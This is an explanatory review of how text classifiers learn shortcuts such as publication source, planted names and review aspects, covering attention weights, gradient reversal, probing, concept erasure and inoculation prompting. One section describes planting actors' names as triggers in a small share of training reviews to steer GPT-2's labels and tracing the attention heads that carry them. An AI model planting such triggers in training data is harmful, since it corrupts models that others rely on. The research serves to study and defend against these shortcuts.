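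Neural networks have no single weight per word, so researchers often look at attention weights instead. An attention layer computes a weight for each word position, with the weights summing to 1, and uses them to average the vectors at those positions. McHardy and colleagues show these weights for two satirical articles. In the first, the ordinary model's weights were concentrated on "dpo", a parody of the news agency dpa that appears only in the publication *Der Postillon*. A second model, trained to ignore the source, gave "dpo" no weight and concentrated on "series of murders". In the other article, the ordinary model's weights were spread evenly, while the second model's emphasised a joke about mothers-in-law.

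These examples show which positions the attention layer weighted most heavily, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of a word found only in one publication. But a word's contribution to the label also depends on its vector. A word with weight 0.9 contributes nothing if the label classifier responds to nothing in its vector, while a word with weight 0.1 and a strong vector may decide the label. Because this network reads the text in both directions before the attention layer, the vector at "dpo" also contains information from the surrounding words. Deleting "dpo" and checking whether the prediction changes would be a better test. Two selected articles also can't establish how often a model behaves this way.

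### Actor names planted in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, altered actors' names in film reviews and then traced the effect through the network. They shortened IMDb reviews to two sentences and replaced the names automatically. Their training set had 24,862 reviews, half of them positive. They put one actor's name into about 0.3% of these, roughly 72 reviews, all positive, and another actor's name into a similar number of negative reviews. One pair, chosen arbitrarily, was Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler. They then trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to classify the reviews.

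About 10,000 test reviews each appeared in three versions that differed only in the name. The accuracies below are averages over four models, each trained with a different pair of actors.

| Verdict of the review | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A name that contradicted the verdict lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. Only the name changed, so the drop shows that the model used it. It also shows how much accuracy would fall if the actors' films began to get the opposite reviews. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with a contradictory name. Even when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and matched its usual verdict only 80% of the time, a contradictory name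 lowered accuracy by 4 points.

To find where this happens inside GPT-2, Eshuijs and colleagues used a technique called path patching:

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name and record the difference between its scores for the two labels.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and store the output of every component.
3. Run it on the planted name again, but replace one component's output with the stored one.
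4. Measure how far the difference between the two scores moves. A large movement means that this component carries much of the name's effect.

A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest effects, one of them in particular. Attention heads move information between word positions. These heads gave planted names more weight than random names and pushed the score towards a label. A second round of patching showed that they depended mainly on the first feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers attach information to the name, and that the heads then carry it to the final position, where it counts towards a label regardless of the rest of the sentence.

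They tested this explanation by copying only the activity along this route from a run with the "negative" name into a run with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. With the "negative" name itself, accuracy was 63.5%, so copying this activity reproduced just over half of the effect.

With the heads switched off, a contradictory name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the heads had contributed little to legitimate classification. Nearly all of the remaining drop came from negative reviews with the "positive" name, where accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 73.1% with the original name.

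Eshuijs and colleagues also used their finding to build a measure that corrects the main weakness of attention weights. It multiplies each word's attention weight by the amount of label information the head would move from that position. On reviews without planted names, the measure picked out ratings such as "4/10", a known shortcut in this dataset.

This is the clearest evidence here that a text classifier uses a particular attribute through particular components, but the setting was favourable because the names were single, exact strings. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted the names less often, more components became involved, and the most important head no longer distinguished planted names from random ones. An attribute like product category, which shows up in thousands of words, may not pass through a few heads that someone could switch off. Other heads can also take over when some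 are switched off.

### How gradient reversal works

Gradient reversal tries to prevent the problem during training. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced it in 2015 to help models adapt to new kinds of data, and researchers have since applied it to the source of satirical articles, the topic of texts and the stress of speakers. The version by McHardy and colleagues has three parts: a feature extractor with parameters $\theta_f$, a label classifier that detects satire, with parameters $\theta_s$, and an attribute classifier that identifies the publication, with parameters $\theta_p$. Training repeats the following steps:

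1. The feature extractor turns an article into features, which both classifiers receive.
2. The label classifier predicts satire or regular news, and the attribute classifier predicts the publication. Their losses, $J_s$ and $J_p$, are the average negative logarithm of the probability that each gives to the correct answer.
3. Each classifier adjusts its own parameters to lower its own loss, with $\eta$ setting the size of the step:

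$$\theta_s := \theta_s - \eta\,\frac{\partial J_s}{\partial \theta_s}, \qquad \theta_p := \theta_p - \eta\,\frac{\partial J_p}{\partial \theta_p}$$

4. The feature extractor adjusts its parameters to lower the label loss and raise the attribute loss:

$$\theta_f := \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial J_s}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial J_p}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ is the reversal. As the attribute classifier learns to detect traces of the publication, the extractor keeps changing the features to make those traces harder to detect. With a plus sign, the extractor would learn features that help with both tasks. Developers can discard the attribute classifier after training, so they need to know the attribute only for the training data.

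The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to removing information about the attribute relative to predicting the label. Suppose that one parameter in $\theta_f$ controls how strongly a certain phrase shows in the features, and that raising it by a small unit lowers the label loss by 0.5 and the attribute loss by 2. The bracket in the last equation is then $-0.5 + 2\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it is −0.1, so the parameter grows and the phrase stays in the features. At $\lambda = 0.3$ it is +0.1, so the parameter shrinks. The calculation is the same whether the phrase is a website's name or a good joke typical of one website. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and a very high value can destroy features that the label classifier needs.

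The attribute classifier can fail even when the features still contain information about the attribute, although developers often take its failure as a sign of success. It trains on features that keep changing, partly in response to its own last update, so it may never learn to predict the attribute from the current features. It may also learn to give one wrong answer, as in one of McHardy and colleagues' models, where it predicted the same rare publication for almost every article. Accuracy well below chance can also indicate remaining information. If there are two attribute values and the classifier is right 40% of the time, swapping its answers makes it right 60% of the time.

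### What a fresh classifier can recover

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They took the sentiment labels from emojis, which they then deleted from the tweets. The demographic attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels were predictions based on location and wording, so they reflect dialect closely. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data to make the attribute unrelated to the task label, so neither guessing nor knowing the task label would identify the attribute more than 50% of the time.

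During gradient reversal, the attribute classifier's accuracy settled at around 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the features and trained a new classifier of the same design on them.

| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, ordinary training | Fresh classifier, gradient reversal | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
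| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Gradient reversal removed some of the information, but its own attribute classifier did not show how much was left. Some also remained for tweets that the network had not trained on. In the sentiment task, the newly trained classifier for race reached 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 such tweets.

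Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger attribute classifiers, other values of $\lambda$ and several attribute classifiers at once. Using five attribute classifiers lowered the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but no setting worked best everywhere and none removed the attribute completely. With ten attribute classifiers, or with $\lambda = 5$ in this task, the network could not learn sentiment. Some information probably remains partly because rare words typical of one group occur too seldom for training to correct them. The tweets that fresh classifiers consistently classified correctly did contain rarer words than the others.

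In a version closer to real data, one race made up 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested a new classifier on balanced tweets, and it recovered race 73.5% of the time when the original model had ordinary training and 60.6% when it was trained with gradient reversal.

All of these results concern whether an attribute can be read from a model. Elazar and Goldberg write that classifiers of this kind are likely to base their decisions on demographic attributes, but they never altered an attribute to see whether a prediction changed.

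*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, repeated the experiments on gender and age and narrowed even the finding about readability. On tweets from the same collection but by new authors, the fresh classifier still did slightly better than chance after gradient reversal, at 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other collections of tweets, blogs, reviews and social media posts, it mostly scored between 48% and 53%. The one clear exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%.

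Results were similar for the features from ordinary training. The fresh classifier recovered age 67.9% of the time in the original collection but only 50% to 51% of the time elsewhere, which suggests it had learned patterns specific to one sample of tweets. Like any classifier, a probe can learn shortcuts, so researchers should test it on new groups, as they would the model. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the fresh classifier had recovered the most, and their results give no reason to trust the attribute classifier's score during training.

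### How removal can damage a good classifier

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe for an attribute can rely on evidence about the label even when the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Better probes may not solve this problem. The proof concerns linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution if trained long enough on data that a straight boundary can separate.

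Four invented reviews show how this happens. Each has an opinion feature, which is positive exactly when the verdict is positive, and a category feature, which is positive exactly when the review is about a book.

| Review | Opinion feature | Category feature | Opinion feature after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, book | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, kitchenware | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Negative, book | −1 | 3 | −2 |
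| Positive, kitchenware | 1 | −3 | 2 |

A category probe that uses only the category feature classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. One that uses the sum of the two features is also always correct, since the sum is 2 for books and −2 for kitchenware. Its margin is larger, $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so training selects the sum. Deleting that direction from the features replaces the opinion feature with half the difference between it and the category feature.

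Before the removal, a sentiment classifier that used only the opinion feature classified all four reviews correctly. Afterwards, it has no information for classifying positive book reviews and negative kitchenware reviews, the two most common kinds in the original collection. Its output also now depends on the category, which it previously ignored.

Kumar and colleagues found the same thing with real text when they applied the removal method from *Amnesic Probing* to classifiers trained not to use a given attribute. In one task, the classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the attribute was the presence of negation words. Whenever the attribute and label were correlated in the probe's data, removal eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. A researcher could have wrongly concluded from this fall in accuracy that the classifier had used the attribute. This criticism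 affects Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues' findings that a model used a property more than their result on phrase beginnings, because excessive removal should lower accuracy, and accuracy hardly changed when they removed information about phrase beginnings.

Gradient reversal did not do much better. To measure how far a classifier relies on an attribute, Kumar and colleagues used its accuracy on the minority group, the examples that break the link between attribute and label. Their score is

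$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{minority-group accuracy of the classifier}}{\text{minority-group accuracy of a classifier that ignores the attribute}}\,\right|,$$

so a classifier with 60% accuracy, where one that ignores the attribute has 80%, gets a score of 0.25. In the contradiction task, gradient reversal lowered the score but left it well above zero. In two tasks on tweets, it made no significant difference. It also made a contradiction classifier that had ignored negation words begin to rely on them. Kumar and colleagues recommend this as a basic check, since no removal method should turn a classifier that ignores an attribute into one that uses it.

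Deleting directions stops linear probes from recovering an attribute, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent. Later methods have tried to remove the information that linear probes miss. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a method that brought probes close to random guessing in some settings. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that suitable classifiers could still partly recover attributes after several earlier nonlinear methods were applied. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says it is uncertain whether such methods remove an attribute or just make it harder to recover.

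### What complete removal would cost

Complete removal may not be desirable anyway. It would impose the plain independence that limits accuracy to 60% on the invented reviews. Parikh and colleagues use a known bound to show the cost for any attribute with two values. With $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for the share of positive labels in the two groups and $e_0$ and $e_1$ for the classifier's error rates,

$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

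Gradient reversal in its standard form aims at exactly this kind of independence, because its attribute classifier compares all examples regardless of their label.

Parikh and colleagues tested the effect of removing the attribute on five tabular datasets, after discarding half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them. They measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Enforcing independence from the attribute lowered this chance by 0.07 to 0.19, with a drop from 0.90 to 0.71 on a Dutch dataset. Removing the attribute only among examples with the same label lowered it by at most 0.03. On two chest X-ray tasks, each kind of removal lowered it by about 0.01. None of these methods removed the attribute completely, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that removal helped in earlier studies because it was incomplete.

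If the standard form of removal eliminated all information about a nested attribute such as publication source, it would also eliminate all information about whether an article is satire, because the publication determines the label. Removing publication information within each label avoids this problem. It would hide which satirical website an article came from but keep whatever all the satirical websites in the training data have in common, even if that is something other than satire.

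## Product category and sentiment in reviews

Jaiswal and colleagues wrongly credit Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, with showing that a sentiment classifier can learn to detect a product's category as a side effect, and with using an adversarial classifier to learn sentiment features that don't depend on the category. Ben-David and colleagues did train a classifier to recognise product categories, which may be where the confusion comes from, but it had no connection with their sentiment classifier.

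### What Ben-David and colleagues measured

The study examined when a classifier trained on one kind of data, the source, will work on another, the target. It used Amazon reviews in five categories: apparel, books, DVDs, electronics, and kitchen and housewares. Each category had 1,600 labelled reviews and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled ones. Reviews with one or two stars counted as negative and those with four or five as positive. Every classifier took counts of common words and word pairs as input.

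One linear classifier learned to predict a review's sentiment, and another learned to tell apparel reviews from reviews in a second category, such as books. Both used word counts as input. The category classifier received nothing that the sentiment classifier had learned, so its success shows only that people use different words about books and clothes. A probe would have taken its input from the sentiment classifier, but there was little to probe because a linear classifier turns word counts directly into a single score.

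Ben-David and colleagues found that the easier a product category was to tell apart from apparel, the more errors a sentiment classifier made on apparel after training on reviews from that category. The evidence is modest because apparel was the target in every test, which leaves at most four source categories to compare. Most of the tests also mixed some labelled apparel reviews into the training data, with a weight $\alpha$ on the apparel errors and $1-\alpha$ on the others.

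They also calculated that, with numbers close to those of their experiment, book reviews stop being useful once there are about 3,130 labelled apparel reviews. Beyond that point, under their theory, it is better to ignore the book reviews, however many there are, because they differ too much from the apparel reviews to reduce the remaining error.

### The bound on target error

Behind the experiment is a theorem that limits how badly a classifier $h$ can do on the target. Apart from a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled reviews grows, it is

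$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

- **The two errors.** $\epsilon_T(h)$ and $\epsilon_S(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on the target and the source.
- **The divergence.** Take any two classifiers from the permitted family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers on the same words, and compare how often they disagree with each other on source reviews and on target reviews. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs, is half the divergence.
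- **The best joint classifier.** Add up a classifier's error on the source and its error on the target. $\lambda$ is the smallest sum that any classifier in the family achieves.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. On a target review, $h$ can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate on the source plus half the divergence. They can disagree on a source review only if one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

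This divergence is hard to compute for linear classifiers, so Ben-David and colleagues estimated a simpler one from the category classifier. If that classifier mislabels a share $e$ of an even mix of source and target reviews, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 for random guessing and 2 for perfect accuracy. Once the category classifier is right more than 75% of the time, half the estimate exceeds 0.5, and the bound allows a sentiment classifier that is worse than guessing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance was already well above one half. Ben-David and colleagues therefore compared the shapes of the predicted and measured error curves, not their values.

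A large divergence allows a large target error but doesn't cause one. In the invented reviews, the sentiment cue is right 80% of the time. If the link between category and verdict reverses completely, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains the classifiers that use only the category and the cue, half the divergence between the old and new reviews is 0.48. The best joint classifier follows the cue and is wrong on 20% of each set of reviews, so $\lambda$ is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

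| Classifier | Source error | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment cue | 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.20 |

The bound is nearly exact for the classifier that uses the shortcut but useless for the one that doesn't. It can't distinguish them because the divergence and $\lambda$ depend only on the data and the family of classifiers, not on what a particular classifier has learned.

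A more basic obstacle to finding a category shortcut in such experiments is that category may not predict sentiment in the training data. A classifier trained only on book reviews can't use category to predict sentiment, because every review has the same category. A classifier trained on two categories could, but only if one had a larger share of positive reviews. *KinGDOM* (2020) presents a method for adapting sentiment classifiers to new categories. It describes the standard Amazon benchmark, which comes from the same collection of reviews, as balanced between positive and negative. If each category is balanced, a rule based on category alone is right half the time.

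### Transfer between Amazon categories

Later work came closer to the claim by training networks that learn their own features. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) reports that Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) trained one autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input, on source and target data, and then separately trained a classifier on those features. They also measured how well a classifier could separate source from target. Even if such a classifier can identify the product category from the autoencoder's features, learning sentiment did not put that information there, because the features were learned before the network was trained on any sentiment labels.

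Ganin and colleagues did use adversarial training on Amazon reviews, so Jaiswal and colleagues may have had this work in mind. The method is gradient reversal, where the attribute's two values are source and target, and only the source reviews have sentiment labels. It builds directly on the bound, because the divergence between source and target reviews is small if the features make them hard to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues report that the method improved on the best earlier results for this benchmark.

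*Asymmetric Tri-training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) lists the accuracy of Ganin and colleagues' method for every pair of categories:

| Trained on | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | – | 78.4% | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| DVDs | 72.3% | – | 75.4% | 78.3% |
| Electronics | 71.1% | 73.8% | – | 85.4% |
| Kitchen | 70.9% | 74.0% | 84.3% | – |

Transfer worked best between electronics and kitchen appliances, which people presumably describe in similar terms. This fits Ben-David and colleagues' finding. But training on books and testing on kitchen appliances gave 77.9%, while the reverse gave 70.9%. The divergence and $\lambda$ are the same in both directions, so neither explains the seven-point difference.

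Book reviews may be harder to judge. Accuracy was lowest on books for every training category except books itself, for which it was lowest on electronics. Large differences between categories also occur without training on labelled reviews, when a method cannot learn from labels that one category tends to be positive. Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002) classified 410 reviews by checking whether their phrases were more closely associated with "excellent" or "poor". This method was right for 84% of car reviews but only 66% of film reviews.

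The method in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* beat Ganin and colleagues' method on 11 of the 12 pairs, averaging 78.4% against 76.3%. In a separate test on images, it reduced the distance between source and target much less than gradient reversal did, but was more accurate. A small distance isn't enough for accuracy by itself, because if the features were identical for every review, the divergence would be zero, but any classifier would have to guess, and $\lambda$ would be 1.

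These accuracies are useful for anyone who has labelled book reviews and wants to classify reviews of kitchen products. They can't show whether a sentiment classifier uses the product category, because the experiments didn't vary the correlation between category and sentiment.

### A false rule about ambiance

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, created and then reversed such a link, though with an aspect of a restaurant rather than a type of product. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open language model, to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2, which left no counterexamples to the rule "ambiance means a high rating".

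Each prompt included the review and a list of the aspects it mentioned, such as "food, service". Wichers and colleagues added this list to make the false rule easier to learn. In the test data they reversed the link, so that reviews mentioning ambiance now had the lower ratings. They scored the model by its average accuracy over the five ratings, which is the same as UAR.

Fine-tuning on the filtered reviews gave lower accuracy on this test than fine-tuning on data without the false link. Wichers and colleagues plot the accuracies and describe them only in relative terms, so the exact size of the drop is hard to determine.

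To fix this, they stated the false rule in every training prompt and left it out at test time, without changing the training reviews or ratings. They tried six such prompts, one of which included the sentence "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", and averaged the results over at least ten training runs. The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. Even the worst did substantially better than the main alternative, which was to train normally and add an instruction at test time that ratings run from 0 to 4 "regardless of category".

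A prompt stating that ambiance reviews have higher ratings worked better than one telling the model to give them higher ratings. Prompts that made the same false statement about food or shoe size did much worse than those about ambiance.

Wichers and colleagues sketch an explanation. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly a model $M$ relies on the false rule when its prompt is $C$. The original model is $M_0$, the training prompt is $C_s$, and $T^*$ is the degree of reliance that fits the training data best. The reliance that training adds under an ordinary prompt is then roughly

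$$k\,\bigl(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\bigr),$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompt to the ordinary one. Suppose that $T^*$ is 60 on some scale and $k$ is 1. If the prompt doesn't mention ambiance and the original model doesn't rely on it, training adds 60. If the prompt already raises reliance to 50, training adds only 10. The model can fit the ratings by following the prompt, so it has less reason to adopt the rule permanently.

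This predicts that the best training prompts are those that most strongly induce the error before training. To test it, Wichers and colleagues gave the original model each prompt and measured how much more accurate it was on reviews that fit the false rule than on reviews that broke it. This gap correlated at 0.90 with accuracy after training. A developer could therefore compare candidate prompts without training a model with each one.

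They also repeated the experiment with food in place of ambiance and without the list of aspects, so the model had to recognise food from the review itself. The method again did significantly better than the alternatives. Stating the ambiance rule when training on data without the false link did no significant harm.

Riché and Warncke (2026) raise a different explanation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Training with any fixed prompt can teach the model to show the learned behaviour only when that prompt is present. Some of the benefit could come from this effect, which can also suppress behaviour that developers want. It probably doesn't explain all of the benefit for the restaurant reviews, because the prompts about food and shoe size were also fixed and helped much less.

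The method has two practical drawbacks. Developers need to know the false rule before they can write it into a prompt. The trained model can also still apply the rule. When the test prompt stated the rule again, this model relied on it more than the normally trained model did.

Training a model further on its own answers doesn't seem to reduce its reliance on the shortcut. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models with 7 to 70 billion parameters the same kind of ambiance shortcut, then had them label new reviews and trained them on those labels. Reliance on the shortcut fell in half of the 173 runs, as expected by chance, and the average change was under 4 percentage points. A model that has learned the shortcut may well use it to label the new reviews, which would repeat the error in its training data.

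### Other links that researchers planted in reviews

The ambiance design comes from *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which tested several aspects in four collections of reviews. For each aspect, the researchers usually removed the negative reviews that mentioned it from the training data, so that every remaining mention was in a positive review. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, and measured its accuracy on test reviews with balanced ratings.

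They measure bias by comparing a model's accuracy on reviews with and without the aspect. If mentioning food makes a model 5 points more accurate on positive reviews and 5 points less accurate on negative ones, the bias is 10 points. For five ratings, they average the bias over pairs of ratings.

| Reviews | Aspect | Bias, original data | Bias, one-sided data | Accuracy with aspect, original data | Accuracy with aspect, one-sided data |
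|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, 5 ratings | Food | −0.7 | 14.9 | 74.1% | 58.1% |
| Restaurants, 5 ratings | Ambiance | −0.9 | 7.0 | 75.7% | 66.0% |
| Shoes, 5 ratings | Colour | 1.4 | 15.0 | 55.5% | 48.2% |
| Films, 2 labels | Comedy | 2.5 | 5.1 | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| Yelp, 2 labels | Food | 3.4 | 3.9 | 97.1% | 97.6% |

The experiments in the last two rows come closest to testing the effect of category. Comedy is a genre of film, and Yelp covers businesses from restaurants to airports and zoos, so a mention of food is a strong clue to the kind of business. The planted link had little effect in both. Landeiro and Culotta's experiment with horror films also lowered accuracy by only a few points. Models could already distinguish positive from negative reviews very accurately in these collections, so a shortcut could add little. Choosing among five ratings is harder, and the aspects had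 a much larger effect on that task. Part of the drop may come from having fewer training reviews, but it averaged only 1.5 points on reviews that didn't mention the aspect, against about 5 on those that did.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias. A model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the original film reviews had a bias of 12 points for reviews that mentioned music, but its accuracy differed by less than 3 points between reviews that mentioned music and those that didn't. Its gains on positive reviews offset much of its losses on negative ones.

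They also put the link into GPT-3.5's prompt, in eight example reviews with ratings, instead of into training data. When the examples that mentioned an aspect were all positive and the others all negative, bias usually increased, but average accuracy fell by less than one point. The best remedy for the fine-tuned models was to have ChatGPT insert the aspect into reviews with the ratings that were lacking among those that mentioned it. On the original data, this reduced the average size of the bias from 4.9 to 2.7 points, while discarding reviews until the ratings were balanced reduced it to 3.4.

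Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted links in 100,000 Amazon book reviews and two other collections. The label for the book reviews was whether readers had found them helpful. In one version they inserted a word that matched the label in 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other half, and never matched it in the test data. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, which adds up a loss and a penalty for each half $e$:

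$$\sum_e \Bigl[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \bigl\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \bigr\rVert^2 \Bigr]$$

$R^e(\Phi)$ is the loss of the model $\Phi$ on that half, and $\lambda$ here sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is large if multiplying all the model's scores by a number $w$ slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss. A model that treats the inserted word as 80% accurate is overconfident in the first half and underconfident in the second, so it is penalized in both.

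Across three datasets and three ways of introducing the link, this method raised accuracy by 7 to 58 percentage points when the link was reversed in the test data. When the link stayed the same in the test data, the method lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points. A shop could use the method against a category shortcut only if the link between category and sentiment already varied within its training data, for example from one year to the next.

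Testing the claim about the 2010 paper would require training a sentiment classifier on data where reviews of one product type are mostly positive and reviews of another are mostly negative, then testing it with the proportions reversed. None of these experiments does quite that, and such tests seem to be rare. The existing results make it likely that a classifier would use product category if category and sentiment were strongly linked and the reviewer's verdict were hard to tell from the text. They give no reason to expect a large effect on ordinary positive or negative reviews.

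### Shortcut or unfamiliar vocabulary?

Ben-David and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy between categories to differences in vocabulary. In their sample reviews, one reviewer calls a book's characters "hackneyed", while another mentions a deep fryer's "defective" lid. A classifier trained on books may never have seen "defective" and so miss the complaint. They expect that a single classifier could work well for all products by giving every positive word a positive weight and every negative word a negative weight. If so, $\lambda$ is small, and a classifier trained on one category loses accuracy on another because it hasn't learned enough words.

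A category shortcut is a different problem, because the classifier recognises the words and draws the wrong conclusion from them. The two can produce the same overall accuracy. Suppose that a classifier relies on the sentiment cue, but half of the reviews on a new website express their opinion in unfamiliar words. It is right 80% of the time on the familiar half and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 65%. The category rule would also score 65% if 65% of the book reviews and 35% of the kitchenware reviews on that website were positive. Their errors fall in different places:

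| Reviews | Accuracy with unfamiliar words | Accuracy of the category rule |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, book | 65% | 100% |
| Negative, book | 65% | 0% |
| Positive, kitchenware | 65% | 0% |
| Negative, kitchenware | 65% | 100% |

Real classifiers won't give such clean results. For example, a classifier may always predict "positive" when a review contains only unfamiliar words, but it would do so for both books and kitchenware. If it had learned a category shortcut, its default prediction would depend on the category.

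Pre-trained language models can extend a shortcut to words that never appeared in fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues found that DistilBERT gives similar internal features to words for the same aspect, such as "teal" and "maroon". If burgers and salsa appear only in positive training reviews, a model may therefore also lean towards "positive" the first time a review mentions a Thai steak. Hiding the ten words most closely associated with each aspect reduced the bias in most cases but didn't eliminate it. Poor results on a new product could then come from a shortcut learned on a similar one.

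Researchers can separate the two causes by varying the proportion of positive reviews and the product category separately. If they test on the training categories with different proportions of positive reviews, the vocabulary stays familiar, so a drop in accuracy on negative book reviews relative to positive ones suggests a shortcut. To measure the effect of vocabulary, they can balance positive and negative reviews within each training category and then test on a new category. They also need to compare the result with that of a classifier trained on the new category, because reviews of some products are harder to classify than others, as Turney's car and film reviews suggest.

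## Publication source and satire

A satire detector needs thousands of training articles labeled as satirical or regular. Judging articles one at a time is slow, so most researchers label whole publications. Every article from *The Onion*, an American satirical site, counts as satire, and every article from *The New York Times* counts as regular news. In *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features*, Yang, Mukherjee and Dragut (2017) collected about 16,000 satirical articles this way from 14 websites that openly call themselves satirical.

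These labels are easy to collect and mostly right. However, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2020), which describes another satire detector, points out that one of Yang and colleagues' sources is a blog with many posts, such as ironic film reviews, that are neither satire nor news.

A more serious problem is that the method makes publication a nested attribute, meaning that each publication has only one label. Yang and colleagues left out websites that mix satire with true and false news because experts would have had to label those articles individually. This kept the labels clean but excluded the publications that could have supplied examples of both labels. A classifier can therefore detect satire perfectly in this corpus by identifying the publication, and removing all information about the publication from a network's features would also remove the information about the label.

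### The German satire corpus

McHardy and colleagues suspected that detectors trained on such data mostly learn the characteristics of publishers. They couldn't check this on Yang and colleagues' data, which doesn't include each article's source, so they collected 329,862 German articles from 2000 to 2018. The newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* supplied 54% of them, and the satirical site *Der Postillon* supplied 53% of the satire. Satirical articles averaged 269 words, compared with 663 for regular news. McHardy and colleagues left the publications' names in the text to keep the data realistic.

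McHardy and colleagues' network processes an article's first 500 words through a bidirectional recurrent layer and an attention layer. A satire classifier and a publication classifier share the resulting features. In the adversarial version, gradient reversal with strength $\lambda$ trains these features to hinder the publication classifier. For comparison, they trained the network on satire alone, froze it, and trained a publication classifier on its features as a probe. They randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to choosing $\lambda$ and 10% to the final test.

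| Model | Satire precision | Satire recall | Satire F1 | Publication accuracy | Publication F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.9 | 37.8 |
| No adversary | 99.0 | 50.1 | 66.5 | 55.7 | 49.3 |
| Adversary, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 99.4 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 54.8 | 39.5 |
| Adversary, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 85.0 | 42.5 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Publication F1 is averaged over the publications, weighted by their number of articles. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it fell by almost 10 points, while satire F1 fell by only half a point. At $\lambda = 0.7$ the publication classifier predicted one rare satirical site for nearly every article, and satire F1 fell by about 10 points. McHardy and colleagues infer from this last result that the two tasks share some cues and can't be fully separated, as expected with a nested attribute.

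They conclude that ordinary networks learn to recognise publications rather than satire, and that the adversary is crucial for directing attention to satire. In their best-known example, the adversary shifts attention away from "dpo", *Der Postillon*'s parody of a news agency's name. But attention weights are weak evidence of what decides a prediction, and the adversarial network could still have recognised *Der Postillon* from other words.

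### Satire or *Der Postillon*?

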